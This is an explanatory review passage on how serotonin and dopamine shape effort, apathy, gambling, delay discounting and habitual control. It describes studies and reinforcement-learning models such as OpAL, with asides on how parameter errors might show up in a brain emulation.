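Serotonin drugs may make effort weigh less in people's decisions, whereas dopamine drugs seem mainly to increase the weight of rewards. In *A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost*, Meyniel, Goodwin and colleagues (2016) gave healthy volunteers a placebo or escitalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between neurons. They analysed data from 58 people, tested up to three times over eight weeks. In each 30-second trial, volunteers earned money for as long as they squeezed a grip above a target force, and could rest whenever they liked. Those on escitalopram earned an average of £35.90 per visit, compared with £30.10 on placebo.

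The researchers used a model in which a sense of cost builds up during a squeeze until it reaches an upper level, and the person then rests. The cost drains away during the rest until it reaches a lower level, when they are ready to squeeze again. The length of a squeeze is the distance between the two levels divided by the speed of the build-up. With that distance fixed at 1, the average speed was 0.16 per second on placebo and 0.11 on escitalopram, a drop of 31 per cent. These speeds correspond to squeezes of about 6 and 9 seconds, while the actual averages were 7.6 and 10.2 seconds.

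A greater tolerance for discomfort could also lengthen the squeezes, by raising the limit. But the cost would then have further to fall, so the rests should have become longer too, and they did not. Escitalopram also did not significantly change the parameters for the effect of money. Volunteers taking it did seem to respond more to larger payments, but in the model this happens without any change in how much they valued money. A larger payment raises the limit by a certain amount, and the more slowly cost builds up, the more seconds of squeezing that amount adds. A researcher who looked only at how strongly people responded to money could have mistaken a change in effort cost for a change in reward sensitivity.

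*Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs* reports a similar effect on mental effort. After a week on a serotonergic antidepressant, healthy people gathered more information before deciding, apparently because deliberating felt less effortful. Serotonin may therefore affect several kinds of cost, including the cost of waiting that Doya assigned to it.

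However, Meyniel and colleagues cite an animal study in which drugs of this type reduced effort, and reports that they can cause apathy in patients. The difference in squeezing was already present about three days after the volunteers started escitalopram, although such drugs usually take weeks to improve mood. The experiment also cannot show whether escitalopram dulled the sensation of effort, as a painkiller might, or reduced the weight that effort carried in the decision. An emulation might squeeze for the same length of time whether an error changed how effort felt or how much it counted in the decision.

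### When dopamine drugs do not relieve apathy

Evidence from Parkinson's patients suggests that low dopamine causes apathy. Patients off medication are less willing to work for large rewards. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes a study in which unmedicated patients at an early stage of the disease squeezed less hard than healthy people, particularly for small rewards. The patients who had lost the most dopamine terminals in one part of the brain showed the greatest loss of effort.

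But all Parkinson's patients lose dopamine, and most do not have apathy. Those who do often remain apathetic on dopamine drugs, as the apple experiment showed. The 2025 review by Le Heron and colleagues reports that in a second experiment, on mental effort, medication also changed choices in the same way whether or not patients were apathetic. In separate clinical trials, the dopamine drug piribedil reduced apathy in patients with electrodes implanted in their brains to treat their movement symptoms, but another dopamine drug, rotigotine, had no significant benefit. Drugs that raise acetylcholine can also help, even though Doya's scheme assigns acetylcholine to the learning rate and not to motivation.

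These findings do not rule out dopamine. Doctors choose the dose that best controls a patient's movements, and this may be too low for the separate dopamine pathways that support motivation. The 2025 review suggests testing patients on a higher dose than usual, as well as on and off their normal dose. If the higher dose made apathetic patients accept small rewards again, a local shortage of dopamine would be a plausible explanation for their apathy. None of the studies in the review reported such a test.

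Apathy might also begin with a loss of dopamine and then outlast it. The same review suggests that small changes in learning could gradually turn a motivated person into an apathetic one. In the basic model, someone who learns too little from good outcomes will end up with low stored values for many activities. Restoring dopamine would improve their future learning, but the low values would remain until new experience raised them, and an apathetic person may not do enough to get that experience. An emulation with this learning fault could behave like the original person at first and become apathetic months later.

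## Dopamine gain and risk-seeking

Dopamine drugs often fail to relieve apathy, but in a minority of Parkinson's patients they cause compulsive behavior. Some patients gamble away large sums, while others cannot stop shopping, eating or seeking sex. To explain this, researchers use models with another parameter, dopamine gain, which sets how much an action's possible benefits count in a decision relative to its possible costs.

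### The Go and NoGo pathways

Much of the brain's dopamine goes to the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. When the cortex signals a possible action, such as placing a bet, Go neurons in the striatum promote it and NoGo neurons oppose it. Extra dopamine favours the action by making Go neurons more active through D1 receptors and NoGo neurons less active through D2 receptors.

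Dopamine also affects learning. A burst after a good surprise strengthens the connections from the cortex to the Go neurons and weakens those to the NoGo neurons. A dip after a disappointment does the reverse.

Go neurons learn more from bursts and NoGo neurons more from dips, probably because D2 receptors are far more sensitive to dopamine than D1 receptors. By the estimates in Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, dopamine at its resting concentration of 60 nanomolar occupies about 6 per cent of D1 receptors and 86 per cent of D2 receptors. A fall to zero would empty most of the D2 receptors but make little difference to D1. A burst to 1,000 nanomolar would raise D1 occupancy to 50 per cent, but D2 occupancy only to 99 per cent.

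### Learning from good and bad outcomes

If this account is right, dopamine medication should change which outcomes Parkinson's patients learn from. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, tested 30 patients and 19 healthy people of similar age. Participants repeatedly chose between Japanese characters and learned from feedback which ones tended to be correct. The best character was correct 80 per cent of the time and the worst 20 per cent. Participants then saw the characters in new pairs, where choosing the best character suggested learning from good outcomes and avoiding the worst suggested learning from bad ones.

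Patients on medication were better at choosing the best character, while patients off medication were better at avoiding the worst. A plausible explanation is that unmedicated patients have too little dopamine for strong bursts, so they learn mainly from dips. Medication restores the bursts but may keep D2 receptors occupied during a dip, so the NoGo neurons don't respond to it.

Anne Collins and Michael Frank turned this account into equations in 2014, in the Opponent Actor Learning model, or OpAL. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, describe the model and revise it. For each action, OpAL stores a Go strength, G, and a NoGo strength, N. Both learn from the prediction error, δ:

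G ← G + α_G G δ

N ← N − α_N N δ

Each update is proportional to the current strength, so a strong connection changes faster than a weak one. Suppose G and N both start at 1, both learning rates are 0.1, and every surprise has size 1. (In the full model, surprises shrink as expectations improve.) The illustrative table shows three characters.

| Character | G | N |
|---|---|---|
| Best, after ten good surprises | 2.59 | 0.35 |
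| Middle, after no surprises | 1 | 1 |
| Worst, after ten bad surprises | 0.35 | 2.59 |

The Go strengths distinguish the best character from the middle one more clearly than they distinguish the middle one from the worst. The NoGo strengths do the opposite. To choose, the model gives each action a score and applies the softmax rule to the scores:

score = β[(1 + ρ)G − (1 − ρ)N]

Here ρ is the dopamine gain. At ρ = 0, Go and NoGo count equally. At ρ = 1, only Go counts. With β at 0.5, the player then chooses the best character over the middle one 83 per cent of the time but avoids the worst only 66 per cent of the time. At ρ = −1, only NoGo counts, and the two percentages swap. Changing the gain at the moment of choice reproduces the pattern in the patients, even though what the player has learned stays the same.

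### Effects on learning and on choice

A drug could therefore change behaviour by altering either learning or choice. Researchers can separate these effects by varying medication independently during learning and testing. Mikhael and Bogacz cite a later experiment suggesting that the result with the Japanese characters depends on whether patients are medicated during the final test, not during learning. So the 2004 study may have measured how patients used what they had learned rather than how they learned it.

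Jaskir and Frank describe stronger evidence from rats that chose between a small certain reward and a gamble with the same average payout. After a failed gamble, NoGo neurons were more active during the next decision, and the rats were more likely to choose the certain reward. When experimenters stimulated these neurons with light during the decision, risk-seeking rats gambled less, while risk-averse rats did not change. If the stimulation had only made choices more random, the risk-averse rats should have gambled more.

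Dopamine drugs can also affect learning. *Dopaminergic Drugs Modulate Learning Rates and Perseveration in Parkinson's Patients* (Rutledge, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2009) fitted learning models to patients' choices in a game whose payoffs kept changing. The drugs altered learning from good outcomes but not from bad ones. They also made patients less likely to repeat a choice, whether or not it had paid off, which neither Go nor NoGo learning explains.

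If an emulation's dopamine gain were wrong only at the moment of choice, its choices would be different from the start, and correcting the gain would restore its old preferences. If the error affected learning, its effects would build up gradually and remain after the gain was corrected, as with apathy.

### A gain that follows the environment

The original OpAL model treats ρ as fixed for each person or drug condition. Jaskir and Frank's revision, OpAL*, instead adjusts it to how often the current environment gives rewards. Once the model is confident in its estimate of the reward rate, p, it sets

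ρ = k(p − 0.5)

In most of the simulations, k is 20, so a reward rate of 0.55 is enough to raise ρ to 1 and silence the NoGo pathway completely.

This helps most when rewards are rare. Suppose one button gives a reward 30 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. A standard learner that tries the best button will often get nothing, lower its estimate of that button and switch to a worse one it has tried less. Low dopamine avoids much of this switching because it relies on the NoGo strengths, which distinguish bad options well. In simulations, OpAL* learned to choose the best button more reliably than standard learning models, and its advantage grew with the number of buttons. But the adjustment only helps if the estimate of the environment is roughly right.

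OpAL* also corrects a flaw in the learning rule. With a learning rate of 0.1, a good surprise followed by an equally bad one multiplies G by 1.1 and then by 0.9, leaving 99 per cent of it. N shrinks by the same amount. After 100 such pairs, both have fallen to about 37 per cent of their starting values, and they eventually approach zero, which would leave dopamine with nothing to amplify. To prevent this, OpAL* lowers the learning rate as its estimates of the environment become more certain, and scales prediction errors to the range of possible rewards.

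Human choices also vary with the environment. In an experiment that Jaskir and Frank describe, people chose between a certain $2.70 and a 50 per cent chance of $7.13. They gambled more often when large payoffs were common in the surrounding trials. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* reports that people also took more risks just after seeing a pair of options that was better than they expected. If changes in dopamine cause these shifts, an emulation would need to reproduce how dopamine responds to circumstances as well as its average level.

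### Encoding an option's mean and spread

Mikhael and Bogacz give G and N a different meaning. In their model, good surprises increase only G and bad surprises increase only N, while both strengths gradually decay:

G ← G + α max(δ, 0) − λG

N ← N + α max(−δ, 0) − λN

Here λ is the rate of decay. An option that always gives the same reward causes good surprises at first, so G grows and N stays near zero. An option that sometimes gives a large reward and sometimes gives none keeps causing both good and bad surprises, so G and N both grow. The difference between G and N therefore tracks the option's average reward, and their sum tracks the spread of its rewards.

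Möller and Bogacz (2019), in *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, show that, under certain conditions, the same kind of learning makes G the payoff of an action and N its cost. They give the action the value

value = D·G − (1 − D)·N

where D is the dopamine gain on a scale from 0 to 1. At D = 0.5, Go and NoGo count equally. This is the OpAL score apart from an overall scaling, with D = (1 + ρ)/2. Substituting the average, (G − N)/2, and the spread, (G + N)/2, gives

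value = average + (2D − 1) × spread

An option's risk, or spread, therefore adds to its value when dopamine (D) is above 0.5 and subtracts from it when D is below 0.5.

This illustrative table compares three options. The fair gamble wins or loses 1.6 points with equal probability, and the safer one wins or loses 1 point. The third has the same spread as the fair gamble but loses 0.1 points on average.

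| Dopamine gain (D) | Fair gamble (G = 1.6, N = 1.6) | Safer option (G = 1, N = 1) | Losing gamble (G = 1.5, N = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

At a gain of 0.5, the fair gamble and the safer option are equally attractive. At 0.65, even the losing gamble is more attractive than the safer option. An emulation with this error might remember the odds perfectly and still prefer the gamble that loses money.

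Animal experiments broadly support the predicted effect. In an experiment described by Mikhael and Bogacz, rats could press one lever for a single food pellet or another for a chance of four. Drugs that activated either D1 or D2 receptors increased the overall share of risky choices, and drugs that blocked either receptor reduced it. Mikhael and Bogacz's model reproduced these results fairly well, although they fitted three parameters to only eight averages for each drug.

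The same parameter can account for changes in willingness to work. Möller and Bogacz simulated an experiment in which rats could press a lever for tasty pellets or eat ordinary chow for free. After a drug that blocks D2 receptors, the rats ate 2.1 grams of pellets instead of 7.2, and 7 grams of chow instead of 3.9. When the pellets were free too, the rats still strongly preferred them. The drug apparently made the effort count for more without making the pellets less attractive. In an emulation, too low a gain might therefore look like the effort-related problems described in the previous section, and too high a gain might look like recklessness.

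The Japanese-character experiment, however, contradicts the version that tracks spread. A character that is correct half the time has the most variable outcomes, so high dopamine should make it more attractive. Patients on medication should therefore find it harder to prefer the best character and easier to avoid the worst. Frank and colleagues found the reverse. Mikhael and Bogacz suggest that the brain may not treat the word "correct" as a reward, and predict that the pattern would reverse or nearly disappear if real money were used instead. Jaskir and Frank reply that many studies have replicated the original pattern. OpAL therefore has better support for how G and N depend on reward probability, but both models predict that raising dopamine gain can increase gambling.

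### Gambling on dopamine agonists

Pramipexole is a dopamine agonist, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly. Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease for problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. At least one of these affected 17.1 per cent of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Problem gambling affected 5 per cent of all the patients.

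Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the difference could partly reflect which patients receive agonists. The drugs still likely contribute to the gambling, because it can stop when patients come off them. But that recovery does not show which parameter the drug changed, or whether the gambling expressed the patient's own values.

A higher dopamine gain would make the possible winnings count for more in each decision. Alternatively, an agonist might keep D2 receptors active after a loss, which would prevent patients from learning how bad a bet is. Mikhael and Bogacz report that in the Iowa gambling task, in which participants learn about decks of cards by drawing from them, medicated patients choose the risky decks more often than healthy people, whereas patients who have never taken the medication do not. But the risky decks in the standard task also lose money over time, so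 choosing them could reflect poor learning as easily as a taste for risk.

### Other reasons to gamble

Poor learning from losses can make people gamble even if they aren't attracted to risk. For example, suppose a button pays one point half the time, and a player has a learning rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. By the formula used earlier for depression, the player's stored value for the button settles around 0.75 instead of the true average of 0.5, so the player prefers it to a guaranteed 0.6 points. If an experimenter states the odds, the player doesn't have to learn them, and this preference should disappear.

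Lower loss aversion could also be responsible. Most people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone who counts losses double will refuse a coin flip to win £15 or lose £10, because the weighted average is −£2.50. If they start to count losses and gains equally, the average is +£2.50 and they will accept. Their choice between a certain £10 and a 50% chance of £20 should not change, since neither option involves a loss.

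When the choice is between a gamble and nothing, lower loss aversion looks the same as higher dopamine gain. The model gives losses (1 − D)/D times as much weight as wins, where D is the dopamine gain. That ratio is about 1.9 when D is 0.35 and 0.5 when D is 0.65. Researchers can separate the two by offering a choice between a certain amount and a gamble with no possible loss. Dopamine gain still affects that choice if the brain counts missing out on the certain amount against the gamble.

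Some people may be attracted by a large prize without liking risk in general. For example, a person might be offered a certain £90 or one of two gambles that also average £90. The first gamble pays £80 nine times out of ten and £180 otherwise, while the second pays £100 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. The gambles have equal spread, so someone who likes variability should prefer either one to the certain £90, while someone drawn to large gains should prefer only the first.

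### Levodopa and gambling for gains

The best evidence on what dopamine changes comes from a study that stated the odds of each gamble to rule out effects of learning. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2015), in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, gave healthy volunteers levodopa (L-DOPA) or a placebo. The volunteers chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of success. Some gambles involved only gains, some only losses, and others either a gain or a loss. For this last type, the guaranteed amount was zero.

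Levodopa increased gambling only when all the possible outcomes were gains or nothing. In the fitted model, the drug changed a Pavlovian approach parameter, which represents a general pull towards options that offer gains, regardless of the exact amounts. It did not change risk aversion. Lower loss aversion does not explain the result, because it should have mainly affected the mixed gambles. Nor does a uniform rise in dopamine gain, which would have encouraged gambling in all three conditions.

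Jaskir and Frank argue that a changing dopamine gain could produce the same result. In their account, an offer of pure gains is better than the average offer in the experiment, so it raises dopamine, and levodopa amplifies the rise. Loss trials cause no such rise for levodopa to amplify. Their simulations reproduced the pattern, but the model's selectivity was partly built in, because Jaskir and Frank had specified that levodopa would act only on offers with a positive value.

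Offering people a gamble whose prize is smaller than the certain amount could distinguish the explanations. A Pavlovian pull could still make people somewhat more likely to gamble. OpAL* predicts no such increase, because the gamble has no advantage over the certain amount for dopamine to amplify.

### Why most patients do not gamble

In the 2010 survey, about five out of six patients taking an agonist had none of the four disorders. According to the models, the same drug could have very different effects depending on a person's existing dopamine gain. In the last table, for example, the losing gamble beats the safer option only when the gain exceeds about 0.58. A drug that raises the gain by 0.1 would lead a patient who starts at 0.5 to begin making bad bets, but not one who starts at 0.4.

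The size of the response can also differ between people. In the levodopa experiment, gambling for gains increased more in volunteers who had received a higher effective dose. Parkinson's disease also damages the striatum unevenly. According to the dopamine overdose hypothesis, a dose that restores dopamine in the badly damaged parts, which control movement, can overstimulate healthier parts involved in motivation. Patients with the same symptoms and dose could therefore have different dopamine gain in the circuits that influence gambling.

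Past experience may also matter. Dopamine gain amplifies the Go strengths a person has already learned, so it has little to amplify in someone who has never enjoyed betting. This would fit the survey's finding that impulse-control disorders were more common in people with a family history of gambling problems, although such a history could also reflect inherited differences in dopamine. The disorders were also more common in patients who were younger, unmarried or current smokers, which the models do not explain.

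The harm from an emulation error therefore depends on more than its size. The same small rise in dopamine gain might have no visible effect in an emulation of one person and cause ruinous gambling in an emulation of another, depending on each person's original gain and what they had learned about betting. Even in the second case, the problem might not appear until the emulation had a chance to bet.

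## Discounting of delayed rewards and serotonin

The gambles described so far paid out at once. When a reward comes later, the discount factor, γ, shrinks its value with each step of delay, so a reward of r points that arrives after n steps is worth

value = γⁿr

Suppose a person can take 10 points now or 20 points after five steps. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9⁵ × 20, or 11.8 points, so they wait for it. If γ is 0.8, it is worth only 6.6 points, so they take the 10. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.87. (These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this section that describe imaginary people.)

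Errors in the discount factor γ compound with delay. An emulation with a γ of 0.8 instead of 0.9 would give a reward five steps away a little over half its proper value, and a reward twenty steps away less than a tenth. It might make everyday choices fairly normally but still abandon the original person's long-term plans.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The rule above is exponential discounting, in which every step removes the same fraction of the value. Experiments on people and animals usually fit hyperbolic discounting better:

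value = r / (1 + kD)

Here D is the delay and k is the discount rate. The first few steps of delay remove a lot of value, and later steps remove much less.

The two rules make different predictions when both rewards are delayed further. The table shows the value of each reward at its original delay and with ten steps added.

| Choice | Exponential (γ = 0.8) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points now, or 20 after 5 steps | 10 against 6.6 | 10 against 8.0 |
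| 10 points after 10 steps, or 20 after 15 | 1.1 against 0.7 | 2.5 against 3.6 |

The exponential discounter prefers the 10 points both times, because the extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion. The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 20 points, then changes their mind when the 10 points are less than two steps away. People do something similar when they resolve to save their wages and then spend them on payday. An emulation that broke its resolutions this way would not necessarily be faulty, since the original person may have done the same.

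The shape of the discount curve also depends on the task. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006) gave 20 men a game in which waiting for one reward used up time they could have spent earning others. Most discounted exponentially, which earned them the most money overall. Discounting can therefore be a sensible response to limited time as well as a lasting trait.

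### What else looks like impatience

Someone with a high discount factor γ can still take the smaller reward. They may value 20 points later more than 10 points now, but fail to stop themselves from taking the 10. This is a failure of response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. It should happen less often if they can commit to the later reward in advance, or if they have to keep doing something to get it instead of sitting still.

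Doubt is harder to distinguish from discounting. If a promised reward has a probability s of surviving each step of delay, its value becomes

value = (sγ)ⁿr

A perfectly patient person, with a γ of 1, who thinks s is 0.8 will value the 20 points at 6.6, and so will a person with a γ of 0.8 who thinks s is 1. Their choices depend only on the product of s and γ, so no number of trials can distinguish the two people unless the researcher changes s, for example by guaranteeing the later reward. Similarly, an emulation might refuse to save only because it doubts that anyone will still be running it next month.

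A person might also be unable to imagine the future clearly enough for a later reward to attract them. If so, asking them to picture a particular occasion when they would enjoy the reward should make them more patient. This should have less effect on someone who already pictures the occasion vividly but doubts it will happen.

### Lowering serotonin through diet

Researchers can test Doya's proposal that serotonin sets γ by lowering serotonin in healthy volunteers through their diet. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that people get only from food. Volunteers eat little protein for a day and then drink a mixture of amino acids that lacks tryptophan. Several hours later, the tryptophan in their blood has fallen sharply, and researchers assume that serotonin in the brain has fallen too.

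Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues (2007), in *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, tested 12 men on three days, each time after a drink with a different amount of tryptophan (none, a standard amount or an excess). In a brain scanner, the thirsty volunteers chose between a white square that gave 0.8 millilitres of a soft drink and a yellow square that gave 3.2 millilitres. Black patches covered both squares. Each choice took 2.5 seconds and removed some patches from the selected square, and the reward came when that square was clear. The yellow square usually started with more patches and so took longer to clear.

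The drinks did not affect the men's choices, but they did change brain activity. The researchers calculated the value of the coming reward with six settings of γ, from 0.6 to 0.99, and looked for parts of the striatum whose activity followed each set of values. Activity in the lower part followed the short-sighted values, calculated with low γ, most strongly after the drink without tryptophan. Activity in the upper part followed the far-sighted values, calculated with high γ, most strongly after the drink with extra tryptophan. A hyperbolic model gave similar results.

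If this is right, the brain has several discount factors at once, and serotonin shifts the balance between them. With a γ of 0.6 per step, the larger drink is not worth waiting three extra steps (7.5 seconds) for, but with a γ of 0.99 it is worth waiting almost six extra minutes. An emulation would then need the right balance between circuits, which a single γ could not describe.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The sample was small, and a change in patience that doesn't affect choices is hard to distinguish from a change in something else. Tanaka and colleagues argue that scans can detect effects too subtle to appear in behaviour, and note that earlier studies of tryptophan depletion in healthy people also found no change in choices. *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia to understand the contributions of serotonin and dopamine* simulates the same task with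 a serotonin parameter that is not a discount factor but behaves much like γ.

An overlapping team did find a change in choices, reported in *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans* (Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues, 2008). In this double-blind experiment, 20 men each tried the same three kinds of drink. After the drink without tryptophan, they chose the small, early reward more often, which was explained by steeper discounting in the fitted model. They learned about the rewards as quickly as before, so slow learning does not explain the result. Other human experiments provide weak evidence for the same effect. *Differential Associations of Dopamine and Serotonin With Reward and Punishment Processes in Humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled effect on discounting of −0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.67 to −0.02).

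Animal studies conflict too. Rats with depleted serotonin often choose small, immediate rewards, but *Activation of the central serotonergic system in response to delayed but not omitted rewards* cites experiments in which the effect was temporary or absent. The paper suggests the brain may compensate for the loss.

Tryptophan depletion is also an imprecise method. *The serotonin theory of depression* questions whether it reliably lowers serotonin in the brain, and lists other possible effects, including changes in blood vessels. Even if it does lower serotonin, it affects more than patience. In *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans*, depleted volunteers were worse at adjusting when the outcomes of their actions switched.

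### Mice that wait for food

Experiments on mice can target serotonin neurons far more precisely. *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons on patience* (Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2018) used mice genetically modified so that these neurons respond to blue light. An optical fibre delivered the light to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a deep cluster of neurons that supplies serotonin to much of the brain. To get food, a mouse had to keep its nose in a hole. On some trials no food came, and the researchers timed how long the mouse waited before giving up.

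| Chance of food | Pellets | Delay before food | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 s | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 25% | 1 | 3 s | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25% | 3 | 3 s | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |
| 75% | 1 | 6 s | 11.00 s | 12.23 s |
| 75% | 1 | 2, 6 or 10 s | 13.51 s | 18.05 s |

Ordinary mice waited equally long with and without the blue light, so the light itself did not cause the longer waits. Serotonin neurons therefore do affect waiting, at least in mice. But stimulating them lengthened the wait only when food was likely, and most when its timing was unpredictable. A higher discount factor γ does not easily explain this pattern. A 25 per cent chance of three pellets is worth as much on average as a 75 per cent chance of one, so a higher γ should have made both more worth waiting for.

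Miyazaki and colleagues, who include Doya, suggest that stimulation makes a mouse more confident that food is coming. Suppose food arrives on 75 per cent of trials, equally often after 2, 6 or 10 seconds. If 6 seconds have passed without food, it will either come at 10 seconds or not at all. Each happens on 25 per cent of trials, so the chance of food is now 50 per cent. A mouse that believed at the start that 95 per cent of trials give food would put the chance at 86 per cent. When food always comes at 6 seconds, a mouse that has waited much longer has good reason to leave, however confident it was at the start.

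This explanation fits the results, but the researchers built it after seeing them. They assume, without explaining why, that stimulation raises confidence more when food is already likely. If they are right, low serotonin would make an emulation doubt that future rewards will arrive, rather than value them less because they are delayed, and guaranteeing those rewards might restore its patience.

Stimulation might instead make time seem to pass more slowly. Miyazaki and colleagues reject this idea because, in an earlier experiment, stimulation early in the wait had no effect. According to *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception*, most studies that found an effect suggest that more serotonin speeds up the internal sense of time, which should make a wait feel longer.

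The effect also depends on where serotonin acts. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting for future rewards* reports that stimulating serotonin fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in predicting outcomes, was highly effective at promoting patience. An emulation could have the right total amount of serotonin and still be impatient if too little reached this region.

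### Serotonin and punishment

Nathaniel Daw, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed in 2002 that serotonin opposes dopamine. If dopamine bursts signal that an outcome was better than expected, serotonin bursts might signal that a punishment was worse than expected. Researchers can separate this role from discounting by making every outcome immediate. A change in the discount factor γ would then have no effect, but a change in a punishment signal would still alter learning from losses.

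Roshan Cools and colleagues came close to running this test when they asked volunteers to predict whether a picture would lead to a reward or a punishment. Tryptophan depletion, which lowers serotonin, improved predictions of punishment and left predictions of reward unchanged. Discounting does not explain this result. The opponent theory does not easily explain it either, since losing serotonin should weaken a punishment signal. Cools and colleagues suggest that short bursts of serotonin stand out more when the background level is low.

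Recordings in mice are a more serious problem. Sugar, food, sex and social contact activated presumed serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, while bitter quinine and electric shocks did not.

### Serotonin and inhibition

Dayan and Quentin Huys developed another account, in which serotonin inhibits actions and lines of thought that seem likely to end badly. A person with normal serotonin who starts to imagine a humiliating conversation soon drops the thought. If serotonin falls, they follow it to the end, and their view of the future becomes bleaker.

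Waiting is a poor test of this theory because a mouse may hold still either out of patience or because serotonin inhibits its movement. In *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation*, Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) therefore added a task in which mice had to press a lever 8 to 64 times for food. Stimulating serotonin neurons should make mice press for longer if serotonin raises the discount factor γ, and press less if it inhibits action.

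Stimulation lengthened waiting in all eight mice but did not change how long they pressed. A more detailed analysis found slightly fewer and slower presses before a mouse first checked for food. Silencing the serotonin neurons shortened waiting, again without affecting pressing. Neither theory predicts this combination. The mice were also used to longer delays when pressing, which could matter. Taira and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which stimulation made mice persist longer at an active task.

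Testing the claim about thoughts requires a different experiment, such as one where a volunteer plans a route that loses 5 points at the first step and gains 10 at the third. Raising γ gives the later gain more weight, so it should make the route more attractive. Stronger inhibition of unpleasant thoughts could make it less attractive, because the volunteer may stop thinking about the route at the loss and never discover the gain.

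### Serotonin as a signal of future value

In 2025 Emerson Harkin and colleagues proposed that serotonin neurons signal the value of future rewards and respond especially strongly when that value rises. Serotonin would then carry the value, V(t), instead of setting the discount factor, γ. Changing the size of a reward while keeping its delay constant would help to distinguish these two roles, because a value signal should change with the size of the reward, while there is no reason to expect γ to change.

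This theory can explain why serotonin neurons are active both when animals receive rewards and while they wait for them. The stimulation experiment fits it less well. If extra firing only signaled that more reward was coming, mice should also have waited longer for three pellets that were unlikely to arrive. The neurons may carry information about value that other circuits use only in some situations.

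The difference matters when someone tries to repair an emulation. If serotonin sets γ, raising serotonin to the right level could restore the original person's patience. If serotonin signals value, a constant increase would make every situation look promising, and the emulation might keep waiting for rewards that will never come.

### From seconds to months

A γ fitted to choices about juice cannot be applied directly to choices about savings. Even with a γ of 0.99 per 2.5-second step, a reward an hour away would have less than a millionth of its value, yet people save for holidays. They evidently adjust their discounting to the timescale of the decision.

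People's ranking by impatience may carry over between tasks better than their discount rates do. Early evidence suggests that people who are impatient when they have to sit through a delay also tend to be impatient when a researcher only describes one. But the tasks differ in more than the length of the delay. A volunteer waiting for juice can do little else and learns about the delay from experience, while someone who chooses £50 next month over £30 today can do other things while they wait.

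Most research on discounting in depression uses described delays of this kind. A meta-analysis by Amlung and colleagues found steeper discounting in people with major depression, but Lempert and Pizzagalli found shallower discounting in people with more anhedonia. The serotonin experiments used delays of seconds, so they cannot show whether serotonin is responsible for either result. Similarly, an emulation that waited exactly as long for juice as the original person would not necessarily make the same long-term choices, such as continuing to pay into a pension.

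## Model-based and model-free control in compulsion

A compulsion can continue long after the person has stopped wanting its result. The basic learning model can produce something similar, because an action's stored value changes only when someone tries the action again and gets a result they didn't expect. Suppose a man has bought a doughnut on the way to work every day for years, and then a new medicine makes sweet food taste unpleasant. The stored value of going into the bakery is still high, so if he relies on it, he will buy several more doughnuts before that value falls enough to stop him.

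In model-free control, the man chooses by the stored values of actions that were rewarded before. In model-based control, he works out where each action leads and how much he wants the result now, so he walks past the bakery on the first morning. The "model" is his own knowledge of what leads to what, not the model that a researcher fits to his choices. Many researchers suspect that people develop compulsions when they rely too little on model-based control, too much on model-free control, or both.

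### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation is the classic way to tell the two kinds of control apart, by testing whether an animal or person still works for a food it no longer wants. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns it to the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat cannot learn from pressing the lever and getting pellets it no longer wants. A rat using model-based control presses less because it knows that the lever leads to unwanted pellets, while a rat using model-free control presses about as much as before.

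*The role of habit in compulsivity* describes a version of this test with rats that could drink condensed milk only for restricted periods, which encourages bingeing. The rats then learned to work for grain or sugar. Devaluation affected their responses less than those of rats that could drink the milk at any time. Bingeing on the milk had apparently made the rats more habitual in working for other foods.

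In people, researchers can count how often someone mistakenly responds for a devalued outcome, but *Goals and Habits in the Brain* points out that these slips do not measure the balance between the two kinds of control very precisely. Most studies of compulsion therefore use a game that poses a similar problem many times.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced this game, now known as the two-step task. At the first stage, the player chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent, and the other has the reverse odds. These odds never change. At the second stage, each screen has its own two symbols, and the player chooses one and either wins money or gets nothing. Each of these four symbols has its own chance of paying, which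 drifts between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

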